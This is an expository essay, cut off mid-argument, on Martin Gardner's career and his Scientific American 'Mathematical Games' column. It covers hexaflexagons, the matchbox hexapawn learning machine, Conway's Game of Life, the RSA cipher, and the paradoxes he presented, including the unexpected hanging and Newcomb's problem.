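# Martin Gardner: his career, his Scientific American column and his writing on logic and paradox

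## How did a philosophy graduate come to write about mathematics?

Martin Gardner (1914–2010) was an American journalist who wrote "Mathematical Games", a column in *Scientific American*, for about twenty-five years. He had a degree in philosophy and took his last mathematics course in high school. His subject was recreational mathematics, which explores mathematics through puzzles, games and tricks and sometimes leads to research. According to *Martin Gardner and Scientific American*, a history on the website devoted to him, the column introduced hundreds of thousands of readers to fractals, the art of M. C. Escher and the RSA cipher, a method of secret communication still in use.

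Gardner also liked paradoxes. A paradox is an argument that seems sound at every step but ends in a contradiction or an unbelievable conclusion, or a pair of seemingly sound arguments that conflict. In July 1973 he introduced his readers to Newcomb's problem. In it, a person chooses between taking one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled them according to its forecast of that choice. Outside mathematics, Gardner annotated Lewis Carroll and, from 1952 until his death, wrote against pseudoscience, which is presented as science but lacks its evidence and methods.

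### From physics to philosophy

Gardner meant to be a physicist. He grew up in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where his father, a geologist, ran a very small oil company. Mathematics and physics were the only school subjects in which Gardner got good grades. He wanted to go to Caltech, which then required two years of liberal arts at another college, so he went to the University of Chicago, intending to transfer. But he "got hooked on philosophy", he says in *The Martin Gardner Interview* (Albers, 2008), "mainly to find out what I believed".

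When Gardner studied philosophy at the University of Chicago, its president, Robert Hutchins, and the philosopher Mortimer Adler wanted to build teaching around a canon of Great Books. *A Delville of a Tolkar* (Auerbach, 2013), a review of Gardner's autobiography, *Undiluted Hocus-Pocus*, reports that he disdained both men and thought their scheme a reactionary attempt to return to medieval Catholic philosophy. He still found the university exciting, partly because Adler made so many people there angry. His account casts doubt on the supposition in Linda Hall Library's *Martin Gardner* (2025) that he profited greatly from the program.

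Gardner took his B.A. in 1936, in the middle of the Depression. He said in Scientific American's *Profile* (1995) that a professional philosopher has no way to make money except to teach, and he did not want to teach. He became a reporter on the *Tulsa Tribune* for what he remembered as $15 a week. Back in Chicago, he wrote news releases, mostly about science, for the university's press office. He also worked as a waiter, a soda jerk and a caseworker for the city's relief administration, with 140 families to visit regularly. He got these jobs more or less by accident, because somebody he knew had heard of an opening. He then spent four years in the Navy, about one of them at a radio training school in Wisconsin and three on a destroyer escort hunting German submarines in the Atlantic.

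After the war, Gardner returned to Chicago on the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education, and took a course in the philosophy of science from Rudolf Carnap. The German-born Carnap was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, the group behind logical positivism. *Martin Gardner and Philosophy & Religion* records that Gardner thought Carnap's was the most influential philosophy course he ever took.

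Gardner took from it Carnap's test for whether an assertion has "cognitive content", which is that logic or observation must be able to justify it. The assertion that a yard contains three feet passes on logic alone, since it follows from what the words mean. The assertion that an iron bar inside a coil becomes magnetic when a current flows passes because anyone can try it. On this view, an assertion that neither logic nor observation could ever settle has no cognitive content, which is different from being false. Carnap put the traditional questions of metaphysics in this class. Tuboly (2024), in *An Introduction to Philosophy of Science*, sets out one of Carnap's own examples, in which two physicists agree on every law of nature, but one adds that the laws hold *with necessity*. Both make the same predictions and check them in the same way, so the added phrase contributes nothing that science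 could use.

Gardner was impressed enough to turn the course into a book. At his suggestion, Carnap's wife, Ina, tape-recorded the lectures when Carnap gave them at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the winter of 1958–59. Gardner edited the recordings into *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, which came out in 1966 under Carnap's name and was later retitled *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Science*. "Every idea in the book is Carnap's, every sentence is mine," Gardner wrote in his autobiography. If so, he deserves part of the praise that the philosopher Wesley Salmon gave Carnap in a 1967 review for his gift for making abstract technicalities intelligible to beginners. Tuboly counts the book among Carnap's best-selling works and says it was used in classrooms around the world.

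In one chapter, Carnap distinguished being predictable from being compelled. A locked door compels a prisoner to stay, and a threat can compel too, but a person who acts from their own character and preferences acts freely, even if someone who knew enough could have predicted the act. Gardner had therefore worked closely on an argument about prediction and free choice some years before he took up Newcomb's problem.

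Auerbach argues that logical positivism remained Gardner's method, and that Gardner, like Carnap, did not see the weaknesses that Quine and others later found in it. But Gardner kept his belief in God, which he knew Carnap's test could not support.

### Learning to write for a living

Gardner took up magic before any of this. His father taught him his first trick, with a knife and small pieces of paper, and according to *Martin Gardner Biography* his first publication was a trick in the magicians' magazine *The Sphinx* in May 1930, when he was fifteen. He never performed professionally. The closest he came was demonstrating Gilbert magic sets in the Marshall Field department store before Christmas when he was a student. There he learned that performers must do a trick for an audience about a hundred times before they do it well. By then they know what to say and don't have to think about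 their hands. He most liked close-up tricks with some mathematics in them, particularly topology, the study of properties that stay the same when a shape bends or stretches.

Selling fiction persuaded him that he could live by writing. He could have had his press-office job back after the war, but *Esquire* bought a humorous story from him, "The Horse on the Escalator". In Albers's *The Martin Gardner Interview Part 2* (2008), he called it his first paid sale. The second, "The No-Sided Professor", was about topology and became one of his most reprinted stories. It showed him that a magazine with no interest in mathematics would pay for a mathematical idea if the story was good enough. He sold *Esquire* about a dozen stories and lived on them for a year or two, until a new editor arrived who did not like them. Around 1947 he moved to New York because there was work there.

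Freelancing there did not pay enough to support a family. A friend at the publisher of *Parents'* magazine was helping to start a children's monthly, *Humpty Dumpty's Magazine*, and wanted "activity features", pages that a child folds, cuts or pokes something through, usually destroying them. Gardner had loved such pages as a boy in a magazine called *John Martin's Book*, and he began by imitating its art editor, George Carlson, before inventing his own. In one, the child made a hole in the mouth of a drawing of a boy called Tony and pulled a white string through from behind, so that Tony slurped up his spaghetti. Each issue also carried a Gardner story about Humpty Dumpty's son and a short poem of moral advice. The work was hard training for a columnist, because for every issue he had to think of a new idea that worked with nothing but paper and write instructions that a small child could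 follow.

He remembered doing this for eight years, at ten issues a year, which made eighty stories. Other evidence conflicts with the eight years. Linda Hall Library dates the magazine to 1952, and in Albers's *The Martin Gardner Interview Part 3* (2008) Gardner also said that he gave up the job to start his column, around the start of 1957, which leaves about five years. *Martin Gardner and Scientific American* gives ten years and says he still had the job well after the column began. Perhaps he kept contributing for a while, which would fit the eighty stories.

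### The hexaflexagon

Gardner wrote for *Scientific American* before he had a column there. In March 1952 it printed his article "Logic Machines", on devices that test whether an argument is valid, with a cardboard cutout for readers. But he got the column through magic. About fifty magicians met on Saturdays in a restaurant in lower Manhattan to show one another tricks, and one of his magician friends, Royal V. Heath, introduced him to a folded paper toy called a hexaflexagon.

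The simplest hexaflexagon starts as a straight strip of paper marked off into equilateral triangles. A few folds and some glue turn it into a flat hexagon of six triangles, with a front and a back. Suppose someone colors the front red and the back blue. If they pinch two neighboring triangles together and push in the opposite corner, the hexagon opens from its center and flattens out again to show a third, uncolored face. One of the colored faces is now hidden in the folds. Longer strips give models with more hidden faces, and finding a way to reach all of them becomes a mathematical problem.

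In a centennial list of Gardner's ten best articles for the magazine, Scientific American traces the toy to Princeton in 1939. Arthur Stone, a graduate student from England, discovered it by accident. He worked out its mathematics with three fellow students, John Tukey, Bryant Tuckerman and Richard Feynman, until the war ended their work and the toy fell into obscurity. Gardner drove to Princeton to find out more, wrote an article about it, and sold it to the magazine for its December 1956 issue.

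Readers took to it at once. Gardner recalled people in advertising offices all over New York making and flexing the models. William Ashworth, who wrote Linda Hall Library's account, was in ninth grade and remembers sitting at the kitchen table cutting, numbering and taping strips. Gerard Piel, the magazine's publisher, asked Gardner whether there was enough similar material for a regular column. Gardner said he thought so, then hurried round Manhattan's used bookstores buying every book on recreational mathematics he could find.

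Scientific American's 1995 profile adds that he owned no mathematics books when he gave Piel that answer, which makes him sound less prepared than he was. He had loved puzzles since boyhood, when his father gave him Sam Loyd's *Cyclopedia of Puzzles*, and a few months before the hexaflexagon article he had published his own book, *Mathematics, Magic and Mystery*. Its preface, which MacTutor's *Martin Gardner* quotes, calls W. W. Rouse Ball's *Mathematical Recreations and Essays* the classic reference work. He told Albers he first bought Ball's book after Piel's offer, so he knew the literature of the subject before he owned the books.

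He lacked ordinary academic mathematics, and he learned it by writing. The early columns are much more elementary than the later ones. Scientific American's *Martin Gardner's Autobiography* quotes his explanation: "That was because I was learning math." He thought his ignorance helped, since he had to struggle to understand each topic and could then explain it to people in the same position. This is surely part of the explanation, but he also had twenty years of practice at explaining things to strangers. Another advantage, he said, was that the column was his only job, so he could spend the whole month on it.

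Accounts of the column give different dates, mostly because their writers count different things. Gardner's hexaflexagon article of December 1956 was a separate feature, but Shannon, in *'Undiluted Hocus-Pocus'*, calls it the first column, an easy mistake because Gardner made it the opening chapter of his first collection. Scientific American's *Flexagon but Not Forgotten* dates the column from 1956 to 1981. The first column proper, on an unusual kind of magic square, appeared in January 1957, and Gardner wrote one every month until December 1980, 288 in all. In 1981 he alternated months with Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and wrote six more, completing the twenty-five years usually given for the column. Two more followed in 1983 and a last one in June 1986, for a total of 297.

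### The books

Gardner estimated that he had written about sixty hardcover books, though *Martin Gardner Biography* says he counted more than a hundred. He was never sure whether to include his many thin booklets for magicians, which explains part of the gap.

His first book on logic was *Logic Machines and Diagrams* (1958), which grew out of the 1952 article. It covers mechanical devices for checking arguments and diagrams that show whether an argument is valid. Gardner had devised a new way to diagram the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and he listed it among four small discoveries of his own. Another was the smallest number of acute triangles a square can be cut into, which the geometer H. S. M. Coxeter included in his textbook. Gardner called all this "low-level math" and continued to describe himself as strictly a journalist.

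His best seller was *The Annotated Alice* (1960), an edition of Lewis Carroll's two Alice books with notes that explain the jokes, the people Carroll caricatured and the chess game that runs through *Through the Looking-Glass*. By the time he spoke to Albers, it had sold over a million copies, including paperbacks and translations, and had never gone out of print. Carroll suited him because both men loved mathematics, puzzles, formal logic and conjuring, as Gardner pointed out. No other children's books contain so many jokes about these subjects, though Gardner did not notice how many until he was in his twenties. He later annotated Coleridge's "The Rime of the Ancient Mariner", the baseball poem "Casey at the Bat" and several works by G. K. Chesterton.

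The columns fill fifteen volumes, from *The Scientific American Book of Mathematical Puzzles and Diversions* in 1959 to *Last Recreations* in 1997. Gardner updated each column before reprinting it, so the books often contain more than the magazine versions. In 2008 Cambridge University Press began to reissue the set in revised editions, starting with *Hexaflexagons, Probability Paradoxes, and the Tower of Hanoi*.

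When Gardner announced in 1980 that he wanted to retire from the column, a delegation from the magazine offered him more money, less work and a secretary. One member of the delegation, who later reviewed his autobiography for Scientific American, still thought his departure a waste more than thirty years afterwards. Gardner wanted time for other books, especially a statement of his philosophical and religious beliefs, which he published in 1983 as *The Whys of a Philosophical Scrivener*. In Albers's *The Martin Gardner Interview Part 4* (2008), he says he went on to write a regular column for *Skeptical Inquirer*, a magazine that examines claims of the paranormal, as well as annotated editions and book reviews. He also wrote a novel in which Dorothy travels from Oz to New York through a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. He wrote his autobiography in 2009 and early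 2010, in his mid-nineties, and, according to *Martin Gardner's Memoirs*, finished it shortly before he died. His son Jim found a publisher, Princeton University Press, which released it in September 2013.

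## How did the column bring new ideas to scientists and programmers?

Old puzzle books gave Gardner enough material to start the column, but not enough for twenty-five years. He told Albers that the column kept going because he heard from people doing creative work with a recreational flavor. They included Solomon Golomb, who proved theorems about shapes made of joined squares, John Conway, a mathematician at Cambridge, Ronald Graham of Bell Laboratories and the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Editors of professional journals considered much of this work too trivial to publish, so Gardner was often the only one publishing it. Graham told Scientific American in 1995 that Gardner inspired people to work on problems by being very good at giving them credit.

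### How Gardner worked

Gardner often spent twenty days researching and writing a column, according to Scientific American's *Math Games of Martin Gardner Still Spur Innovation* (2014). He kept large, orderly files, which he had begun at university, and usually waited until he had enough material for a story that connected several ideas. Then he listed everything he had to say and put it in order at the typewriter. He was largely self-taught in mathematics, though he had audited one course at Chicago, and when he could not judge what readers sent him, he asked people who could.

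Gardner shared news of games with the game designer Sid Sackson. In a diary entry, Sackson (1969) records a phone call in which Gardner told him about a nameless game that a reader in Leeds had just sent. In another call, Gardner asked whether Sackson owned Relate, a commercial game described in a letter from Australia. Sackson found his copy and called him back (Sackson, 1974).

Marjorie Rice, a housewife with a high school diploma, read one of Gardner's columns and began looking for pentagons that can tile a floor, meaning that copies fit together without gaps or overlaps. Regular pentagons don't work because each corner measures 108 degrees, so three around a point leave a gap and four overlap. Rice found several new types of irregular pentagon that do tile. She wrote to Gardner, who sent her result to the mathematician Doris Schattschneider to verify.

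Gardner sent a detailed reply to almost anyone who wrote to him, and his correspondents also brought him other people's discoveries. Conway, for example, told him about Roger Penrose's tiles, which cover an endless floor in a pattern that never repeats. The tiles appeared on the magazine's cover in January 1977, in a picture based on Conway's sketch.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Few readers could use a computer in 1962. In his March column that year, *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, Gardner explained how to make a learning machine out of matchboxes. He took the idea from Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, who had used 300 matchboxes to build a machine that learned tic-tac-toe. Michie played it 220 times in two days. At first he beat it easily, but after the twentieth game it drew consistently, and he gave up after losing eight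 games out of ten. Gardner doubted that many readers would collect 300 matchboxes, so he designed a smaller game, hexapawn, which needs only 24.

Hexapawn uses a three-by-three board, with three pawns on each side. A pawn moves one square forward if that square is empty, or captures an enemy pawn one square diagonally ahead. A player wins by reaching the far row, capturing every enemy pawn or leaving the opponent with no legal move. The matchbox "robot" always plays second. Each box shows one position that the robot can face, with a colored arrow for every legal move, and holds one bead to match each arrow. On the robot's turn, the human finds the right box, shakes it, takes out a bead without looking and makes the move of that color. If the robot wins, all the beads go back in their boxes. If it loses, the human keeps the bead for the robot's last move and puts the others back.

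Suppose the human opens by advancing the left pawn (left and right are the human's). The robot has three legal moves, and the human draws the bead from its box for advancing its middle pawn to the center. The human's right pawn captures that pawn and now stands in the center. The robot can capture it from the left or the right, or advance its own right pawn. The human draws the bead for the advance. Nothing now blocks the center pawn, so the human moves it to the far row, wins, and confiscates the bead for the robot's last move.

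The next time this position comes up, the box holds only the beads for the two captures. Capturing from the left also loses, because it clears the way for the human's left pawn. After that defeat, only the bead for capturing from the right remains, and that move wins because it leaves the human with no legal move. The robot's opening move was also a mistake, since the human could have left it unable to move by advancing the right pawn. But the robot keeps the bead for that opening until somebody finds the reply. This helps explain why, as Gardner pointed out, the machine learns faster against a better opponent.

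Gardner charted a typical tournament of 50 games. The robot started with no strategy, and nobody gave it one. It lost 11 of the first 36 games, and by then it had learned to play perfectly.

Gardner also used the column to discuss real learning machines. He thought they posed the greatest threat of unpredictable behavior, because they do what they have learned and not what anyone told them. Their programmers soon lose track of what is going on inside, whereas a reader with a matchbox machine can open the drawers and count the beads. When the Soviet grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik reportedly said that a computer would one day play chess like a master, the American chess expert Edward Lasker called this nonsense. Gardner replied, correctly, that Lasker was the one talking nonsense, and suggested that a machine could gain experience quickly by playing against itself.

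### The Game of Life

Gardner said in 1993 that the five columns that drew the most response from readers were on Golomb's shapes, Penrose's tiles, Newcomb's problem, Conway's Game of Life and the RSA cipher. The hexapawn column was not among them.

Conway showed Gardner the Game of Life during a visit, on Gardner's own Go board, along with about fifty other things he wanted to talk about. It has no opponents and nobody wins. The player chooses a starting pattern on an endless grid of cells and watches what the rules do to it. Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, gave the rules, which depend only on how many of a cell's eight neighbors are live:

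- A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives.
- A live cell with fewer than two dies of isolation, and one with more than three dies of overcrowding.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life.

All births and deaths in a step happen at the same time. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbors and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come to life. After one step the row has become a column of three. In the second step the top and bottom cells die, the middle one survives, and new cells appear to its left and right, restoring the original row. Conway called this pattern a blinker.

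Conway had experimented for a long time to find rules whose results were hard to predict. He conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever, and offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this before the end of 1970. Gardner promised to forward readers' proofs to Conway and suggested possible disproofs, such as a "gun", a pattern that keeps shooting out moving objects. The column also described an object that a gun could shoot, the glider, a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

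In November 1970 a group at M.I.T.'s Artificial Intelligence Project won the prize. One member, Michael Speciner, had written a program to display Life on an oscilloscope. Bill Gosper used it to find a pattern that grows into a gun, which fires its first glider at step 40 and another every 30 steps after that. Each glider adds five live cells, so the population grows without limit, which disproves Conway's conjecture.

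Other readers answered another question that the column had left open. Conway had followed one five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 steps without learning how it would end. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan at Case Western Reserve University found that it settles into a repeating state after 1,103 steps, Gardner later reported in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Scores of other people confirmed their result.

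Robert Wainwright, one of the readers who took up the game, recalls in *Conway's Game of Life* that the column only mildly interested him at first, but a couple of days later he found an old checkerboard and a jar of pennies and tried it. In March 1971 he started a newsletter, *Lifeline*, which ran to eleven issues. According to LA Weekly, it grew out of the response of about 150 players. Time's *Flop of the Century?* reported that a major computer conference in Washington had a paper on Life on its agenda. Gardner also repeated an estimate that the craze had cost the nation millions of dollars in unauthorized computer time, but he did not say who had made it, and his only example was an unnamed computer expert who installed a switch under his desk to hide Life from his bosses. The newsletter and the solved problems are much better evidence of the column's influence.

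In his second column on Life, in February 1971, Gardner connected the game to older research. In the 1950s John von Neumann had proved that a pattern on a grid could build a copy of itself, but his pattern needed about 200,000 cells, each with 29 possible states. Gardner asked whether Life, with only two states, could do the same. He suggested that streams of gliders might carry signals as a computer's circuits do, and that if they could, the next question would be whether a pattern in Life could construct others. Players were still working on this forty years later. In 2010 they announced a pattern that copies itself and destroys the original, and in November 2013 they built the first one that copies both itself and its instructions.

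### A cipher with a public key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. For an unbreakable cipher, the key had to be as long as the message, and a courier might have to carry it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford proposed that each person publish a method for encoding messages to them and keep the decoding method secret. Anyone could then send them a message without meeting them first, and it would stay secret provided nobody could work out the decoding method from the public one.

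Diffie and Hellman had no fully satisfactory way to do this, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at M.I.T. found one in 1977. Gardner explained their system, later called RSA after their initials, that August in *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knew a fast way to recover the primes from their product.

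Small numbers show how the method works. The receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with a power, 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33 again, which leaves a remainder of 4. The receiver chose 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so finding it requires the separate primes. Anyone can factor 33, so this version isn't secure, but the M.I.T. group used primes of 64 and 65 digits. The same arithmetic gives a signature, because if the receiver encodes a message with the secret power, anyone can decode it with the public one and so know who sent it.

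Rivest recalls in ACM's *Oral History of Ron Rivest* that the group approached Gardner because factoring was then an obscure specialty and they hoped he would know people who worked on it. Gardner got excited about the cipher instead and hurried a column into print. It included a message encoded with a 129-digit number, a $100 prize for the first reader to decode it, and an offer to mail the group's technical memo to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

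Thousands of people asked for the memo. Rivest writes in *The Early Days of RSA* that 4,000 copies were mailed. Many readers waited more than four months for theirs, according to *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023). Someone had warned the group that sending the memo might break the law on arms exports, which covered cryptography, and M.I.T.'s lawyers did not clear the mailing until December.

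US security officials were uneasy about this kind of research, but their part in the delay is unclear. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to a professional society for engineers, giving only his home address. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), he warned that papers at the society's upcoming symposium might violate the arms export act. The agency's director denied trying to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The NSA objected officially in 1980, when it told the National Science Foundation that openly publishing research Adleman and Rivest were proposing would seriously harm national security. The foundation still funded both after some negotiation over conditions.

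Gardner's cipher message was decoded in less than seventeen years, although the column's title referred to "millions of years". The forecast came from a letter to Gardner in which Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years (Atkins, Graff and colleagues, 1995, *The magic words are squeamish ossifrage*). In April 1994 Atkins and three colleagues factored Gardner's 129-digit number, after about 600 volunteers had run the calculation on more than 1,600 machines for less than 220 days. They used the decoded sentence as the title of their paper and donated the $100 to the Free Software Foundation.

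The estimate was probably wrong even for 1977. Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest miscounted the zeros and should have said 4 quadrillion years, though he could not remember how he got the figure. But the main reason it failed was better mathematics. Rivest had assumed an extremely fast imaginary computer, and Atkins and colleagues calculated that the same computer, using a newer method, would have a fair chance of finding the factors in two months. The result did not break RSA, since users could choose longer numbers, and Rivest says the challenge helped establish how long they needed to be.

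Gardner warned readers that nobody had proved the cipher safe, but he thought it almost certain to withstand attack. He opened the column with Edgar Allan Poe's remark that human ingenuity can solve any cipher it can invent, and he quoted it in order to disagree. Scientific American's 2014 article praises him for this opening but wrongly treats the quotation as a hedge.

### How much difference did Gardner make?

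Admirers make larger claims than these cases can support. Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and writer, thought his whole generation of mathematicians had grown up reading Gardner. The introduction to *Scholars and Others Pay Tribute to "Mathematical Games" Columnist Martin Gardner*, which Scientific American published when he died, says that he "single-handedly popularized recreational mathematics in the U.S." That can't be quite right, because Gardner himself grew up on Sam Loyd's puzzles, and by 1956 the magazine's editors already wanted more mathematics, partly because James Newman's *The World of Mathematics* had become a surprise best seller.

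People's accounts of their own lives deserve more weight. Ian Stewart, who later inherited the column, says that as a teenager he learned from it that people were still creating new mathematics. Dennis Shasha, a computer scientist, found it at fourteen in a magazine whose other articles he mostly couldn't follow past the first page, and he eventually wrote a puzzle column of his own. Rivest says many computer scientists "cut their teeth on" Gardner's column. But the magazine asked Gardner's colleagues for tributes, and nobody asked the readers who enjoyed the column and went into unrelated fields. Teenagers who turned first to the mathematics page may also have been heading for mathematics already.

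Letters, programs and solved problems show that the column reached people and that they acted on it, but not what they would have done otherwise. That is easier to guess for some discoveries. RSA, for example, would have become public without Gardner. The M.I.T. memo was four months old when his column on RSA appeared, and the journal article followed in February 1978. Rivest (2026) notes in *On the growth of cryptography* that researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented the method earlier in secret. The public probably learned of RSA about six months sooner because of Gardner, and by Rivest's account there was little commercial market for the cipher until the web arrived in the 1990s.

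How much Life depended on Gardner is harder to judge. Conway seldom published his recreational discoveries, so the game might have been known only to his friends for years. But at M.I.T. around 1960, Edward Fredkin had found a simple grid in which patterns copied themselves, and people there might have arrived at something like Life by themselves. Rice's pentagons are the discovery most likely to have depended on Gardner, since she found the problem in his column and had no professional contacts to send her answer to.

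## What happened when Gardner put paradoxes before his readers?

In 1959 Gardner set a probability puzzle and later had to correct his answer. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? If boys and girls are equally common, there are four equally likely families: two boys, an older boy and a younger girl, an older girl and a younger boy, and two girls. Smith can't have two girls. Of the three families left, one has two boys, so Gardner answered 1/3.

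The answer is 1/3 if somebody asks Smith whether he has at least one boy and he says yes. Of 400 fathers of two, 300 would say yes, and 100 of those have two boys. But the answer is different if somebody meets Smith out walking with one of his children, picked at random, and the child is a boy. All 100 fathers of two boys would have a boy with them, and so would half of the 200 fathers with a boy and a girl. That makes 200 fathers out with a boy, of whom 100 have another boy at home, so the answer is 1/2. Either way, somebody learns that Smith has at least one boy. Gardner conceded that his puzzle was ambiguous because he had not specified how anyone came to know this.

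### The unexpected hanging

In March 1963 Gardner wrote about a paradox that could not be resolved so easily. On a Saturday, a judge who always keeps his word tells a prisoner that the prisoner will be hanged at noon on one of the seven days of the following week, and that he will not know which day until that morning.

The prisoner's lawyer argues that the judge cannot carry out the sentence. If the prisoner is still alive on Friday afternoon, only Saturday will be left, and he will know the day in advance, so the hanging can't be on Saturday. That makes Friday the last possible day, but then he would know by Thursday afternoon, so Friday is out too. The same reasoning eliminates Thursday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Monday and Sunday. But the hangman arrives on Thursday morning, and the prisoner is surprised, as the judge said he would be.

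An extract from Gardner's chapter in Cambridge University Press' *Into the Intro* (2014) traces the paradox to conversations in the early 1940s. D. J. O'Connor, the first philosopher to discuss it in print, stopped at the lawyer's conclusion in 1948 and called the puzzle "rather frivolous". Three years later, Michael Scriven pointed out that the surprise can still happen, which makes the puzzle a paradox.

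Gardner looked for the mistake in a version with only two cards, in the chapter's Spanish edition, *El ahorcamiento inesperado y otros entretenimientos matemáticos* (Gardner, 2018). A friend puts the ace or the two of spades face down and bets $1,000 against ten cents that the player can't deduce which it is before the friend confirms it. The player has to name the ace first. If the card is the two, the friend answers "no", which tells the player the card. To keep his money, the friend would therefore avoid the two, so the player seems entitled to announce that the card must be the ace.

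But this assumes that the ace is safe for the friend. If the player can deduce the ace, the friend loses with either card and has no reason to prefer one to the other, so the player can't deduce the ace after all. That makes the ace safe again, and the argument starts over. Gardner diagnosed a vicious circle in the reasoning. The player would be wise to guess the ace but can't deduce it.

Some later philosophers blamed the assumption that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. To rule out Saturday, the prisoner only has to know on Friday afternoon that the judge's announcement is true. To rule out Friday, he has to know on Thursday that he will still know this on Friday, and each earlier day adds another layer of knowing what he will know. Without the assumption, the lawyer can't rule out every day back to Sunday. Roy Sorensen replied by constructing versions of the paradox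 that don't need the assumption. He called the announcement a "blindspot", a statement that is true but that a particular person can't know, even after hearing it. This is close to Gardner's view, and Sorensen's versions are a good reason to prefer that view to blaming the assumption.

### How Newcomb's problem reached the column

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, thought of his problem in 1960. He had been considering the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Newcomb never published the problem, according to Benford (2010), a physicist who wrote several papers with him.

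Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and friend of Newcomb's, told the philosopher Robert Nozick about Newcomb's problem at a cocktail party. Nozick later called it "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's obituary essay on him. He wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in an essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which came out in 1969, although Gardner dated it to 1970 in his column. Gardner's column of July 1973 was largely a paraphrase of the essay.

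Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only box 2. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already forecast what this person will do. It put the million in box 2 if it expected them to take only that box, and left box 2 empty if it expected them to take both or to decide by something like a coin toss. The person knows all this.

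| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The expected-utility argument favors one-boxing. It weighs each payoff by its probability given the choice. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the person makes. The expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $1,000,000*p*
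- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 0.9, which Gardner used as a cautious figure, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

The dominance argument favors taking both boxes. The predictor filled the boxes a week ago and has left. If the million is in box 2, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If box 2 is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Nozick imagined that box 2 has a glass back and a friend sitting behind it. The friend can see whether the million is there and, either way, wants the person to take both boxes.

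According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the two arguments lead to different answers because the dominance argument compares the choices with the contents of box 2 held fixed, while the expected-utility argument gives box 2 a different chance of being full for each choice. Nozick had tried the problem on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they divided about evenly over what it was.

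### What the readers wrote

Gardner received so many letters on Newcomb's problem that he asked Nozick to write about them. Nozick agreed, and Gardner left a carton of the letters on Nozick's desk at Harvard. Nozick read more than 650 pages, and Gardner published Nozick's response in March 1974 as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. According to Benford, Gardner said after this second column that the paradox had brought in more mail than any other topic.

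Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only box 2 and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor could not exist because assuming its existence led to a contradiction. These replies can't be treated as a survey of the magazine's readers, since people who are proud of their solution are much more likely to write in than people who weren't interested.

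Many of the one-boxers had calculated the cutoff of 0.5005 and saw no paradox. Nozick noted that they had valued every extra dollar equally, and that the cutoff changes for anyone who values a second half-million less than the first. Others objected that the predictor would foresee anyone being persuaded by the dominance argument, and that person would get only $1,000. Nozick thought this missed the point, because two-boxers expect to leave with $1,000 and still think they have chosen correctly. Some two-boxers complained in their letters that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but they didn't change their minds.

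Few of the two-boxers tried to explain where the other side had gone wrong. One who did, the economist William Bamberger, wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what the same person would get from each choice.

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes "without hesitation", because he cared more about free will than about the money. He was a determinist, but he thought any human being worthy of the name would prefer free will if it could exist. If box 2 was empty, he would have given up a million dollars to bet on his own freedom against God's foresight. If it was full, he would have the million and proof that God was not omniscient. In his view, anybody who took only box 2 was showing that they would be a slave for a million dollars. Nozick remarked that no one had made the corresponding case for taking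 only box 2, which either wins the million or shows that the predictor was wrong.

Several readers suggested that the choice might somehow cause the earlier prediction. Newcomb was himself a one-boxer (Benford reports his attitude as "why fight a God-like being?"), but he had devised a variation to trouble people who one-box because they believe in this backward causation. Box 2 holds a slip of paper with a large number on it, and the person wins the million only if the number is prime. The predictor has written a prime if it expects one-boxing. No one's choice can make a number prime. Nozick replied that a believer in backward causation needn't think it can, because the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote down.

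### Evidence and influence

Many letter writers defended one-boxing with the rule that a person may use the dominance argument only if the choice and the state of the world are statistically independent. They are not independent here, because one-boxers usually find box 2 full and two-boxers usually find it empty. Nozick had formulated this rule in his own essay and then rejected it because of the following case.

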